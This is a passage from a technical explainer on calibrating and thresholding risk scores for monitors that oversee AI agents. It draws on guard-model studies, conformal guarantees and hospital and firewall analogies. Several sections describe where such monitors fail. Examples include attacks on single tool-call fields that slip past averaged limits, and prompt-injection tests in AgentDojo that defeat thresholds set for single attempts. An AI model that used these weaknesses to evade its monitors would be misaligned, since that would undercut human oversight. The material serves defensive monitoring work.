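log-odds = −7.70 + 0.0439 × points

The odds now double every 16 points instead of every 10, which partly makes up for the double counting of A and B.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It starts with the observed share of risky actions at each score, from lowest to highest. Wherever a score has a lower share than the one before it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined share, repeating this until no share is lower than the one before. In the example, it merges the scores of 88 and 100 points. Of the 1,056 actions with these scores, 27 are risky, so both scores get 2.6%.

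| Points | Share that is risky | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| 38 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 88 | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| 138 | 24% | 16% | 24% |

Isotonic regression follows the shares more closely here because the table leaves out sampling error. With few labels, it also fits random variation. If a team had labelled only two actions with 138 points and both were risky, isotonic regression would assign that score a probability of 100%. Platt scaling uses all the labelled actions to estimate just two numbers, so it is usually safer for a small sample. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) uses Platt scaling for its agent monitor because only 60 cases were available for calibration, although isotonic regression did about as well in the paper's test.

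Platt scaling is stable, but it assumes a straight line, which in the example gives the top score a probability of 16% instead of 24%. A team with a few dozen labelled risky actions should probably accept an error of this size. A team with several hundred can try both methods and keep the one that does better on separate data.

The last step is to test the probabilities on actions that weren't used to fit them. On the fitting data, Platt scaling always predicts the correct total number of risky actions, and isotonic regression matches the share of risky actions in every band it creates, so good results on that data are no evidence that the probabilities will be accurate on new actions.

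### Checking the probabilities

A *reliability diagram* shows the stated probability for each band on the horizontal axis and the share of actions that proved risky on the vertical axis. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and overconfident warnings lie below it. For the plain sum, the point for all three rules would be at 80% on the horizontal axis and 24% on the vertical axis. When risk is rare, nearly all actions fall in the bottom left corner, so both axes should use a logarithmic scale.

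The *calibration intercept* and *calibration slope* summarise the same comparison in two numbers. Both come from a logistic regression on the stated log-odds:

log-odds of being risky = intercept + slope × stated log-odds

Perfect calibration means an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The intercept measures whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall, and analysts usually estimate it with the slope fixed at 1. The plain sum has an intercept of −1.4, so its predicted odds are about four times too high. Its slope is 0.63, from a second fit that estimates the intercept and slope together. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low.

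The *Brier score* is the average squared error of the probabilities, counting a risky action as 1 and a benign one as 0:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The logistic loss used to fit the weights can also be used to check the probabilities, and is then usually called *log loss*. Lower values are better, and confident mistakes are penalised much more heavily than less confident ones.

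The most common measure in research on language models is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It averages the gaps in the reliability diagram, weighting each band by its number of actions:

ECE = sum over bands of (share of all actions in the band) × |share that is risky − average stated probability|

The weighting makes ECE misleading when risk is rare. A monitor that ignores every rule and always reports 0.1% has an ECE of zero if exactly 0.1% of actions are risky, because all its actions fall in one band. Yet it can't detect anything, because it gives every action the same score. The next table compares this monitor with the other methods, with squared error and log loss summed over all 100,000 actions.

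| Method | ECE, in percentage points | Total squared error | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 0 | 99.9 | 791 |
| Plain sum | 0.25 | 149 | 840 |
| Sum with Platt scaling | 0.04 | 97.3 | 646 |
| Sum with isotonic regression | 0 | 96.8 | 637 |

The plain sum has an ECE of only a quarter of a percentage point, even though it can give a probability of 80% when the correct figure is 24%. The ECE is so low because about 94% of the actions trigger no rule, and their tiny errors dominate the average. Squared error and log loss do show the problem, since the uncalibrated sum scores worse on both than a prediction that ignores the rules.

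Log loss is more useful here than squared error. Platt scaling improves on the constant prediction of 0.1% by 18% in log loss but by less than 3% in squared error, a difference that sampling error could easily hide. Afrin and Shihab also rely mainly on the Brier score and log loss, so that an uninformative constant can't score well.

It also helps to check the probabilities for only the actions that somebody might respond to. Of the 1,096 actions with at least 88 points, the plain sum predicts that 261 are risky, but only 37 are.

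### Correcting for a changed base rate

By Bayes' rule, the odds a model states are, in effect, the odds in its training data multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Dividing by the training odds leaves the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by the odds in live traffic gives the corrected figure:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of the live base rate / odds of the training base rate)

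If half the training actions were risky but only one live action in 1,000 is, the training odds are 1 and the live odds are 1/999. A stated probability of 90% is odds of 9, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

| Stated after training on equal classes | Corrected for one risky action in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
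| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 91% |

The correction subtracts 6.91 from every score in log-odds, or 100 points on the scale used here, so the ranking stays the same. But almost all the useful differences now lie above a stated 99%, which the correction turns into about 9%. A model that answers in whole percentages therefore can't express any corrected probability between 9% and 100%.

Some models explicitly assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. One is *LLaDA-Guard*, from *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026). It compares how plausible a text is as a safe example and as an unsafe one, then uses the assumption to turn that comparison into a probability. Its training set had equal numbers of each. An operator who wants to use its 90% as a probability in live traffic has to correct it for how common unsafe texts are there.

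The live base rate is hard to measure. If one action in 1,000 is risky, labelling 10,000 random actions would find about ten risky ones, which is enough to estimate the rate only to within a factor of about two. The rate may also change when the agent gets a new model.

The formula also requires that only the mix of risky and benign actions changes, while each kind still looks as it did in training. Afrin and Shihab tested a method that estimates the new mix from unlabelled scores and then applies the correction. In simulations where only the mix changed, the method lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and using the true mix lowered it to 0.173. On real changes of task, the method made the Brier score worse in 49% of cases and slightly worse on average. A team that trained its monitor on staged attacks could have the same problem.

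### Probabilities from language models

A monitor can also ask a language model how likely an action is to be risky. The model might write a number, or software can read the probability the model assigned to the word "unsafe". Neither number is guaranteed to match how often such actions are observed to be risky.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the two methods on 490 pairs of answers, where a model had to estimate the chance that answer A was the better one. These are the results for each band of stated probability:

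| Number the model wrote | A was better | Probability of the word | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 12% | 3% | 31% |
| 29% | 41% | 31% | 57% |
| 43% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| 69% | 46% | 69% | 36% |
| 88% | 76% | 98% | 61% |

The written numbers were off by 12 percentage points on average and the word probabilities by 27. One reason the paper gives is that word probabilities reflect the model's confidence after it has committed to an answer. Answer A also won less often when the model wrote about 69% than when it wrote about 43%, although with so few pairs this may be chance. If the pattern is real, no formula that always increases with the written number can correct it.

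Other measurements of judges mostly find overconfidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reported an ECE of 39 to 47 percentage points for GPT-4o, depending on how the test measured confidence. GPT-4o is now old, but *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that some newer models were worse calibrated than older ones when they stated their confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, and two of the leading models tested had lower Brier scores than the human tester.

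*Guard models*, which developers train specifically to label text as safe or unsafe, have similar problems. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Even the best had an average ECE of 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on models' responses. Several gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. These papers measure confidence in whichever verdict the model gives, so a confident "safe" counts as much as a confident "unsafe".

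Two years later, Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models on seven datasets. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 8.75%. The largest Qwen3Guard model was best at ranking unsafe text above safe text but had an ECE of 13.8%. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had nearly the same ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%, but Llama Guard 4's log loss was more than three times as high, probably because more of its errors were extremely confident.

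A model's calibration also depends on how it is run. On one dataset of prompts, Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard, while *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5%. Lek and colleagues used the model's strict mode, which may explain much of the gap. Published figures are therefore a poor substitute for testing the model as it will be used.

Pham and colleagues measured calibration in the setting closest to agent monitoring. On records of long agent runs, six existing guard models had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 22% and 49%. One of them, AgentDoG, was built for such records and classified them best, but its ECE was still 34%.

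#### What recalibration achieved

The usual remedy for a language model is *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of the stated probability by a single number, the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns 98% into 87.5%. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the constant *a*, so it moves all probabilities towards 50% or all of them away from it. It can't correct for a changed base rate, because a stated 90% stays above 50% at any temperature.

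*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that a single temperature cut ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. Liu and colleagues had less success when they fitted each guard's temperature on one dataset and applied it to the others. Average ECE fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, and ECE for one of the best guards rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Pham and colleagues compared several methods on their own small guard model. They fitted the methods on artificial data and tested them on three datasets with unfamiliar formats or policies. *Contextual calibration* measures a model's bias on empty input and corrects for it, and *Thermometer* learns to predict a suitable temperature. The last method penalises misplaced confidence during training. The table gives the ECE for each.

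| Method | Agent runs (ATBench) | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 38.1% | 25.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 22.4% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Contextual calibration | 17.6% | 18.6% | 9.8% |
| Thermometer | 9.1% | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| Penalty during training | 7.9% | 10.0% | 5.9% |

The verdicts' accuracy hardly changed. On agent runs, a single temperature fixed only a small part of the problem, probably because the artificial examples differed from the test data.

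Afrin and Shihab measured how well recalibration carries over. In their main experiment, eight small language models judged whether answers were correct in eight areas, including mathematics, coding and summaries. The models' raw probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%.

| Recalibration | Change in Brier score | Cases it made worse |
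|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on another area | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature, fitted on another area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted on the other seven areas together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on 16 answers from the same area | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature, fitted on 16 answers from the same area | −0.171 | 9% |

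Calibrating with sixteen local labels worked better than using a calibration borrowed from any single area. The method that estimates one parameter also beat the method that estimates two, as expected with samples this small. Isotonic regression did slightly better than Platt scaling on borrowed data, so Platt scaling's advantage with small samples does not always hold.

The stronger judges in the study started with better probabilities, and borrowed Platt scaling made those probabilities worse on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 local answers lowered the score by the same amount.

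Sixteen labels were enough because correct and incorrect answers were both common. If one agent action in 1,000 is risky, a random sample of sixteen actions would almost certainly contain no risky ones. The public datasets also have a far higher share of unsafe cases than live traffic, so a guard model that is perfectly calibrated on one of them would still need the base-rate correction.

### Too few risky actions at the top

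Calibration is hardest for the highest scores, where it matters most. Only 40 of the 100,000 actions in the example set off all three rules, and 10 of these are risky. Even if a team labels all 40, the 95% interval for the true share of risky actions runs from 14% to 40%. If the team labels only 12 and finds three risky, the interval runs from 9% to 53%. Estimating the share to within five percentage points would take nearly 300 labelled actions that set off all three rules, or about 720,000 actions of total traffic.

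The probability at the top of the scale is imprecise, with an interval of 14% to 40%. But that interval excludes the 80% that the plain sum gives, so even a rough calibration can correct a serious error, and the imprecision alone is not a reason for the team to keep its points.

A team can also reduce labelling work by labelling every action in the small top band and only a random sample from the lower bands, as long as it weights the sample correctly. The bottom band still matters because it holds 36 of the 100 risky actions, yet a sample of 1,000 actions from it would usually contain none. When a sample of *n* actions contains no risky ones, the 95% upper limit on the true share is about 3/*n*. Here that is 0.3%, nearly eight times the actual share.

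Wider bands give narrower intervals. Combining all actions with at least 88 points gives 37 risky ones out of 1,096, or 3.4%, with an interval from 2.5% to 4.6%. But actions from bands with estimated risks of 24% and 2.3% then get the same estimate. A sensible compromise is to merge bands only until each contains perhaps ten risky actions, and to show the interval next to the estimate. For example, adding "between 1 in 7 and 2 in 5" to "24.3%" shows a reviewer how uncertain the estimate is.

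Several teams that run the same rules can pool their labels to fit one shared slope, with a separate constant for each team, since the slope depends on the rules and the constant mostly on how common risky actions are in that team's work. Afrin and Shihab's result for the seven pooled areas came close to the result with local labels. Pooling still can't replace local labels completely. Two teams' unlabelled traffic could look identical even though 25% of the actions are risky in one and 75% in the other. Any method that uses only this traffic gives both teams the same answer, so it must be at least 25 percentage points off for one of them. Afrin and Shihab use this argument to prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled data alone.

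Labels from a new area are usually better used to fit a new calibration than to try to prove that a borrowed one fails. Afrin and Shihab devised a statistical test for such failures, but with 1,024 labels from the new area it detected only 13% of the harmful cases.

If labels are too scarce for any of this, a team can report only a ranking. That is enough when reviewers read a fixed number of actions each day, starting from the top, but a team that also wants to multiply each action's risk by its possible loss needs calibrated probabilities.

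## Choosing the threshold

A team must choose a threshold before it can use a score to flag actions. It can do this by comparing the harm from missed risky actions with the harm from false alarms, which requires a calibrated probability. It can also base the threshold on how many actions its reviewers have time to read, a limit on the false-alarm rate, or a statistical guarantee on one kind of error, none of which requires a calibrated probability.

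### Comparing costs

Suppose a review costs $5 in staff time and delay, and a risky action that nobody stops costs $2,000. Reviewing an action that has probability *p* of being risky saves $2,000 × *p* on average, so it is worth doing when:

p > $5 / $2,000 = 0.25%

In the example with rules A, B and C, actions that trigger no rule are 0.04% likely to be risky, and all other groups are at 0.5% or more. The team should therefore review every action that triggers a rule. Adding up the costs for all 100,000 actions gives the same answer:

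| Actions reviewed | Number reviewed | Risky actions missed | Reviews plus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | $200,000 |
| All three rules fire | 40 | 90 | $180,200 |
| 88 points or more | 1,096 | 63 | $131,480 |
| Any rule fires | 5,968 | 36 | $101,840 |
| All | 100,000 | 0 | $500,000 |

The uncalibrated sum happens to lead to the same choice, because its probabilities for these groups also fall on either side of 0.25%. The choices differ if each review holds up a job and costs $100, which raises the threshold to 5%. The uncalibrated sum gives actions that trigger only A and B a 22% chance of being risky, so the team would review all 991 of them for $99,100. Only 22 are risky, so these reviews prevent $44,000 in losses and leave the team about $55,000 worse off.

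A team can skip a separate calibration step if its points already represent likelihood ratios, it has corrected for overlap, and it knows the base rate. With a $5 review and a base rate of one in 1,000, a review pays for itself once the evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.5, or 13 points on the scale where 0 is the base rate and every 10 points double the odds. Gu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to intrusion detectors, where the way to combine alarms that minimises expected cost also ranks them by likelihood ratio.

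The calculation assumes that a review always stops a risky action. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of risky actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the threshold rises to $5 / (0.136 × $2,000), or 1.8%. Lowering the threshold produces more prompts, which can make each review less useful.

It also assumes the team knows the loss and that the loss is the same for every action. An upload that could cost $200 is worth reviewing when the probability of that loss is above 2.5%, while a payment that could cost $200,000 is worth reviewing above 0.0025%, so a team will usually want a separate threshold for each class of tool.

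The same method can set a second threshold, above which the monitor blocks an action without asking anyone. Say reviewers catch 80% of risky actions, and blocking a benign action wastes $50 of work:

- Allowing the action costs $2,000 × *p* on average.
- Asking a reviewer costs $5 plus the losses the reviewer misses, or $5 + $400 × *p*.
- Blocking it costs $50 × (1 − *p*).

Allowing an action has the lowest expected loss when the probability that it is risky is below about 0.3%, asking does from there to 10%, and blocking does above 10%. In the example, the monitor would block actions that trigger all three rules, which are 24% likely to be risky, and ask about those that trigger one or two.

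### Reviewer capacity

If reviewers have time to read 500 of a day's 100,000 actions, they can read the 500 with the highest scores. If each action must be checked before it runs, the day's full list isn't available yet, so the team sets the threshold at the score that 0.5% of recent actions exceeded. Neither method needs labels or probabilities.

Point scores make choosing a threshold awkward because many actions tie. In the example, 40 actions have 138 points and the next 991 all have 100, so no threshold flags about 500. The reviewers can read all 40 and a random 460 of the 991. Because the 460 are chosen at random, the reviewers' verdicts on them also give a fair estimate of how risky all 991 are.

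Reviewing a fixed number of actions each day is risky because the number of dangerous actions can vary. If an attack produces 2,000 high-scoring actions in a day, reviewers who stop at 500 will miss most of them. It is safer to keep the same threshold that day and hold the actions that reviewers don't have time to read.

A team also can't tell whether it has enough reviewers from a threshold based on capacity alone. The lowest-ranked actions these reviewers read are about 2.2% likely to be risky. If a risky action causes a $2,000 loss, reviewing one of these actions costs $5 and prevents about $45 of expected loss. The team should probably hire more reviewers, but it needs calibrated probabilities to make this calculation.

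### A limit on false alarms

A team may know how many false alarms its users will tolerate but not how much harm a missed risky action would do. It can set a maximum false-alarm rate and try to detect as many risky actions as possible within that limit. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, which treats the base rate as unknown, according to *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems*.

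The team should flag the groups with the highest likelihood ratios first, because they add the most detection per false alarm, and continue down the ranking until it reaches the limit on false alarms. Gu and colleagues did the same with combinations of alarms. If flagging the whole last group would exceed the limit, the optimal rule flags a random part of it.

With a limit of 1%, the budget in the example is 999 false alarms:

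| Group | Likelihood ratio | False alarms | Risky actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 320 | 30 | 10 |
| One of A and B, with C | 80 | 60 | 5 |
| A and B only, 94% of the group | 23 | 909 | 21 |

This catches about 35 of the 100 risky actions. A threshold of 100 points on the plain sum uses the same budget but catches 32, because it excludes the second group.

A team needs scores only for benign actions to set the threshold, and it can use scores from unlabelled traffic instead unless an attack is under way. The scores don't have to be probabilities. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) requires only that a higher score means a higher chance of belonging to the class being flagged.

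If the threshold is the lowest one that at most 1% of a sample of benign actions exceed, the true false-alarm rate can still exceed 1%, because a threshold chosen to fit one sample exactly is as likely to be too low as too high. Tong and colleagues simulated this procedure with a limit of 5% on 1,000 separate datasets, and only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%.

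### Guaranteed limits

Tong and colleagues fix this by leaving a margin. They sort the *n* benign scores, consider using the *k*-th lowest as the threshold, and calculate the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the limit α:

chance of exceeding the limit ≤ sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. They then use the smallest *k* for which this chance is acceptably low, for example 5%.

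*Conformal risk control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a weaker guarantee with a smaller margin. For each possible threshold, the team counts the errors among *n* labelled cases, adds one and divides by *n* + 1. It then uses the least cautious threshold that keeps the result within the limit. The probability of an error on the next case, averaged over all the samples the team might have drawn, is then at most that limit.

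With 1,000 benign actions, a limit of 1%, and scores that rarely tie, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Sampled benign actions that may exceed the threshold | Chance that the true rate is above 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Match the sample | 10 | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 46% |
| Tong and colleagues, with 95% confidence | 4 | 3% |

A guarantee that holds on average can therefore still allow the limit to be exceeded almost half the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues show the same thing on medical images, where they set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a program missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%.

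Ties are a problem here too. A threshold of 100 points in the example has a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, which leaves no margin. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, the team will nearly always have to raise the threshold to 138 points, the next possible total. The false-alarm rate then drops to 0.03%, but detection falls from 32% to 10%.

A team can limit missed actions instead of false alarms. With 100 labelled risky actions and a limit of 10%, conformal risk control allows nine misses. However, 36 of the risky actions in the example trigger no rule, so the team can meet the limit only by flagging every action, which makes the guarantee useless. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem. With false alarms under control in both tests, the monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs when its signal came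 from a model trained for that task, and under 80% when it came from a general guard model.

#### What the guarantees assume

Conformal risk control assumes that the labelled cases and the next case are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them would be equally likely. Tong and colleagues' method makes the stricter assumption that cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. Either assumption can fail when the agent's model is updated or an attacker changes tactics.

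Conformal risk control also requires an error that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. False alarms and misses meet this condition, but precision may not. In the example, lowering the threshold from 138 points to 100 cuts precision from 24% to 3.1%, and lowering it further to 88 raises precision to 3.4%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the error can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

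Even a valid guarantee covers only the average over the items the team counted. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) studied attacks that change one field of a tool call, such as an email's recipient. Fields that set where an action is directed made up about 12% of all fields in its tests. A 1% limit on compromised fields overall would still hold if attackers compromised about 8% of these fields and no others. On one benchmark with a 10% limit, only 2.9% of all fields were compromised, but the system let through every attacked field of this type.

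Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of field to avoid averaging across types, but rare types have too little data. With *n* labelled cases, the lowest limit that conformal risk control can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1). The fields that specify where an action goes had 145 to 531 cases per model, enough for limits below 1%. Credential fields had at most 22, so the lowest possible limit averaged 6.7% even for the model with the most cases. Rahman and colleagues therefore pool the rare types, which brings back some of the averaging.

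A team can use three of the four approaches with ordinary points:

| Approach | What it needs besides a ranking | Can it use uncalibrated points? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A probability, the cost of a review and the loss from a miss | No |
| Reviewer capacity | Recent traffic | Yes |
| False-alarm limit | Benign or mostly benign actions | Yes |
| Guaranteed limit | Labelled cases that resemble future ones | Yes |

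### Why most flags are false

About 98% of rule A's flags were false because risky actions are so rare, and even a much better monitor has this problem. Take a million actions, of which 1,000 are risky, and a monitor that detects 90% of risky actions and has a 1% false-alarm rate:

- True flags: 90% of 1,000, or 900
- False flags: 1% of 999,000, or 9,990
- Precision: 900 / 10,890, or about 8%

Perfect detection would raise precision only to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

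*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through a harder case. A small site produces a million log records a day, and about 20 come from two intrusions. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate has to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson believed a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate them all.

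Low precision isn't always a reason to raise the threshold. At $5 a review, checking all 10,890 flags costs about $54,000, while the 900 risky actions among them would cost $1.8 million, so the reviews are well worth it on cost alone. But that comparison is based on careful review, and people who find nothing wrong 11 times out of 12 stop looking carefully.

One solution is to put a second automatic check between the monitor and the reviewer. Suppose this check also detects 90% of risky actions with a 1% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's. The reviewer would then receive 810 risky actions and about 100 benign ones. Precision would be 89%, but overall detection would fall to 81%. Two checks that look for the same signs would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement may be much smaller.

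### Actions, sessions and retries

Users experience a monitor over a whole session, not one action at a time. If a session has 200 benign actions, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99^200 = 87%

Anthropic's automatic reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls, a rate that would interrupt about 55% of such sessions by the same formula. To interrupt only 5% of them, a monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per action. In the example, flagging only actions that trigger all three rules gives a rate close to this, 0.03%, but catches only a tenth of the risky actions.

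The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but they often aren't. If one harmless tool causes most of them, they are concentrated in the sessions that use it, and other sessions have few or none. With a false alarm rate of 1% per action, the share of 200-action sessions with at least one false alarm could be anything from 1% to 100%, so a team has to measure that share directly. The team can score each benign session by its highest-scoring action and use those session scores to set the threshold.

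Schirmer and colleagues set their threshold this way, counting a safe output as one false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold. On mathematical problems, their single threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than more complex methods that modelled each step separately. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) extends the guarantee to entire agent runs, whose actions can depend on each other as long as the runs are exchangeable. It also accounts for runs that are dangerous because several moderate risks add up, which the highest single score would miss.

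#### Fixing the unit first

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that a team must decide what counts as one case before choosing a threshold. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool returns text containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Some monitors read the agent's *activations*, the numbers inside its model as it runs. Each monitor gave a score just after the agent received the text, before anyone could see whether the agent would obey the instructions.

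The agent attempted each task ten times, and Gao treated the ten attempts as one case, which would suit a system that retries its tasks. A safe attempt that set off an alarm counted as a false alarm for the whole case. One activation monitor scored an unsafe attempt higher than a safe one 92% of the time. But with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt.

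Gao then used the same recorded attempts to see what would have happened with fewer attempts per case, setting a new threshold each time. These are the results for a monitor that reads only the visible text:

| Attempts per case | Detected, 5% limit | Detected, 10% limit | Actual false alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 64% | 9% |
| 3 | 19% | 74% | 13% |
| 5 | 9% | 67% | 12% |
| 10 | 5% | 58% | 20% |

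With more attempts, a harmless case has more chances to produce a high score, so the threshold has to rise. With the 5% limit, the higher threshold cut detection from 36% to 5%, even though the monitor and the agent were the same. These figures are rough because each row had only 14 to 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, but a threshold set for single attempts can't be reused for a system that retries.

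The last column shows that false alarms reached 20% in the bottom row, twice the limit. Gao had chosen the thresholds to stay within the limit with 95% confidence, using a method like that of Tong and colleagues. The main activation monitor's rate was 18.7%, and Gao calculates that a rate at least that high had a 0.17% chance if the calibration and test cases came from the same source. They apparently didn't, because the test used different tasks. False alarms were also uneven. With the 5% limit, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of all harmless cases but 14.3% of those that used the messaging service Slack.

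The choice of unit also determines how much data a team needs. Guaranteeing a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent benign cases, and a 1% limit requires 299. If the unit is a session, 299 actions from two sessions count as only two cases. In a second test, on customer-management software, Gao had only 23 independent cases, and even a 10% limit required 29. The system therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms, and Gao notes that its false-alarm rate of zero should not count as a success.

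The right unit depends on who has to deal with a false alarm. If each flag interrupts a user with a prompt, the team should limit the number of prompts per session. If a flag makes an analyst open the full session record, a second flag in that session adds almost no work, so the share of sessions flagged is the better measure.

### Thresholds in lending, hospitals and firewalls

Lenders commonly base the cut-off on a credit score on expected profit and loss. A lender that earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default breaks even with 20 good borrowers for every bad one. On the scale where 600 points means odds of 50 to 1 and every 20 points doubles the odds, this is a score of about 574, and the lender should accept applicants above it. This cost approach works because lenders have calibrated scores and know quite well what a default costs.

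Hospitals rarely have a price for a missed patient. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives 0 to 3 points for each of six measurements, such as pulse and breathing rate, and extra points if the patient is receiving oxygen. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) sets these levels:

| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 in total | Ward staff handle it |
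| 3 on any single measurement | Urgent review on the ward |
| 5 or 6 in total | Urgent response |
| 7 or more in total | Urgent or emergency response, by a team with critical care skills |

The report on the current version, also by the Royal College of Physicians (2017), describes the threshold as a compromise between overwhelming the response teams and never calling them. The teams' capacity was therefore one consideration, alongside clinical judgment and an analysis of patient records.

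Web firewalls that use the same rules can have very different thresholds. CRS blocks a request at 5 points by default, so a single critical hit is enough. The threshold is this low because a rare attack may match only one rule. Cloudflare's *Concepts*, a help page for its firewall, lists thresholds of 25, 40 (the default) and 60 points for its version of the rules. If critical rules keep their usual 5 points, blocking a request takes five, eight or twelve critical hits. A database attack that scores 20 points would pass at all three settings.

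CRS says that setting thresholds this high is not a proper implementation and will let attacks through. Cloudflare doesn't explain its choice on that page, but it warns that file uploads may trigger the rules even at 25 points. A company that protects many websites it didn't build may worry more about blocking those sites' customers. The disagreement is about how to weigh missed attacks against blocked legitimate requests, and it can't be settled from the points because they don't correspond to a probability.

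For new installations, CRS describes a common practice that would also suit agent monitors. The operator turns blocking on from the start with a very high threshold, even 10,000, then lowers it in stages while dealing with the false alarms that appear.

#### When one sign should be enough

The NEWS trigger for a single measurement exists because a total can hide an extreme reading. A patient who takes eight breaths a minute and is otherwise normal has a total of 3, the same as a patient with three slightly unusual readings. If only the total counted, a nurse would decide whether to involve anyone else. With the trigger, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) requires the nurse to inform the medical team and check the patient at least hourly. The group that designed the score expected such cases to be very unusual but didn't want staff to ignore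 them. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* (Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues, 2020) suggests that many emergency patients have symptoms in only one organ, which limits their points although they still need critical care.

NEWS gives each measurement at most 3 points and calls for an urgent response at 5, so no single measurement can reach that threshold, however alarming it is. The cap causes this problem, not the adding of points. Points based on likelihood ratios have no such cap. A sign that is 1,000 times as common among risky actions as among benign ones would get 100 points, enough by itself to reach even odds in the example. CRS avoids the problem by setting its threshold equal to the points for one critical rule.

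Agent monitors may still need overrides for two reasons. First, some losses are very large. If deleting a production database would cost $2 million, a $5 review is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.00025%. Even an action that triggers no rule has a risk of 0.04%, far above that threshold, so every such deletion should go to a reviewer, whatever its score. Second, a rule for a rare and serious event may have fired too few times for anyone to estimate its points, and a ridge penalty would pull them towards zero.

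Each override adds false alarms that no other rule can offset. Rule A would be a poor choice for an override because it fires on 2% of benign actions, so it would interrupt nearly every session of 200 actions. An override makes sense for a rule that almost never fires on ordinary work, or for an action so damaging that the team would want to see it every time.

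## Testing a point score against a model: the hospital evidence

Hospitals have compared point scores with fitted models on millions of patients, a far larger test than anyone has run on AI agents. Most of these studies use NEWS, a point score used in British hospitals. Both NEWS and the models are used to predict whether a patient on an ordinary ward will soon die or need intensive care. The best model is clearly more accurate than the point score, but it also uses much more information, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage comes from the way it combines that information.

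### How NEWS turns vital signs into points

A nurse looks up each measurement in a table and adds the points, for a total between 0 and 20. *The NEWS scoring system* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) gives these values for the current version, NEWS2:

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
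| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Receiving extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
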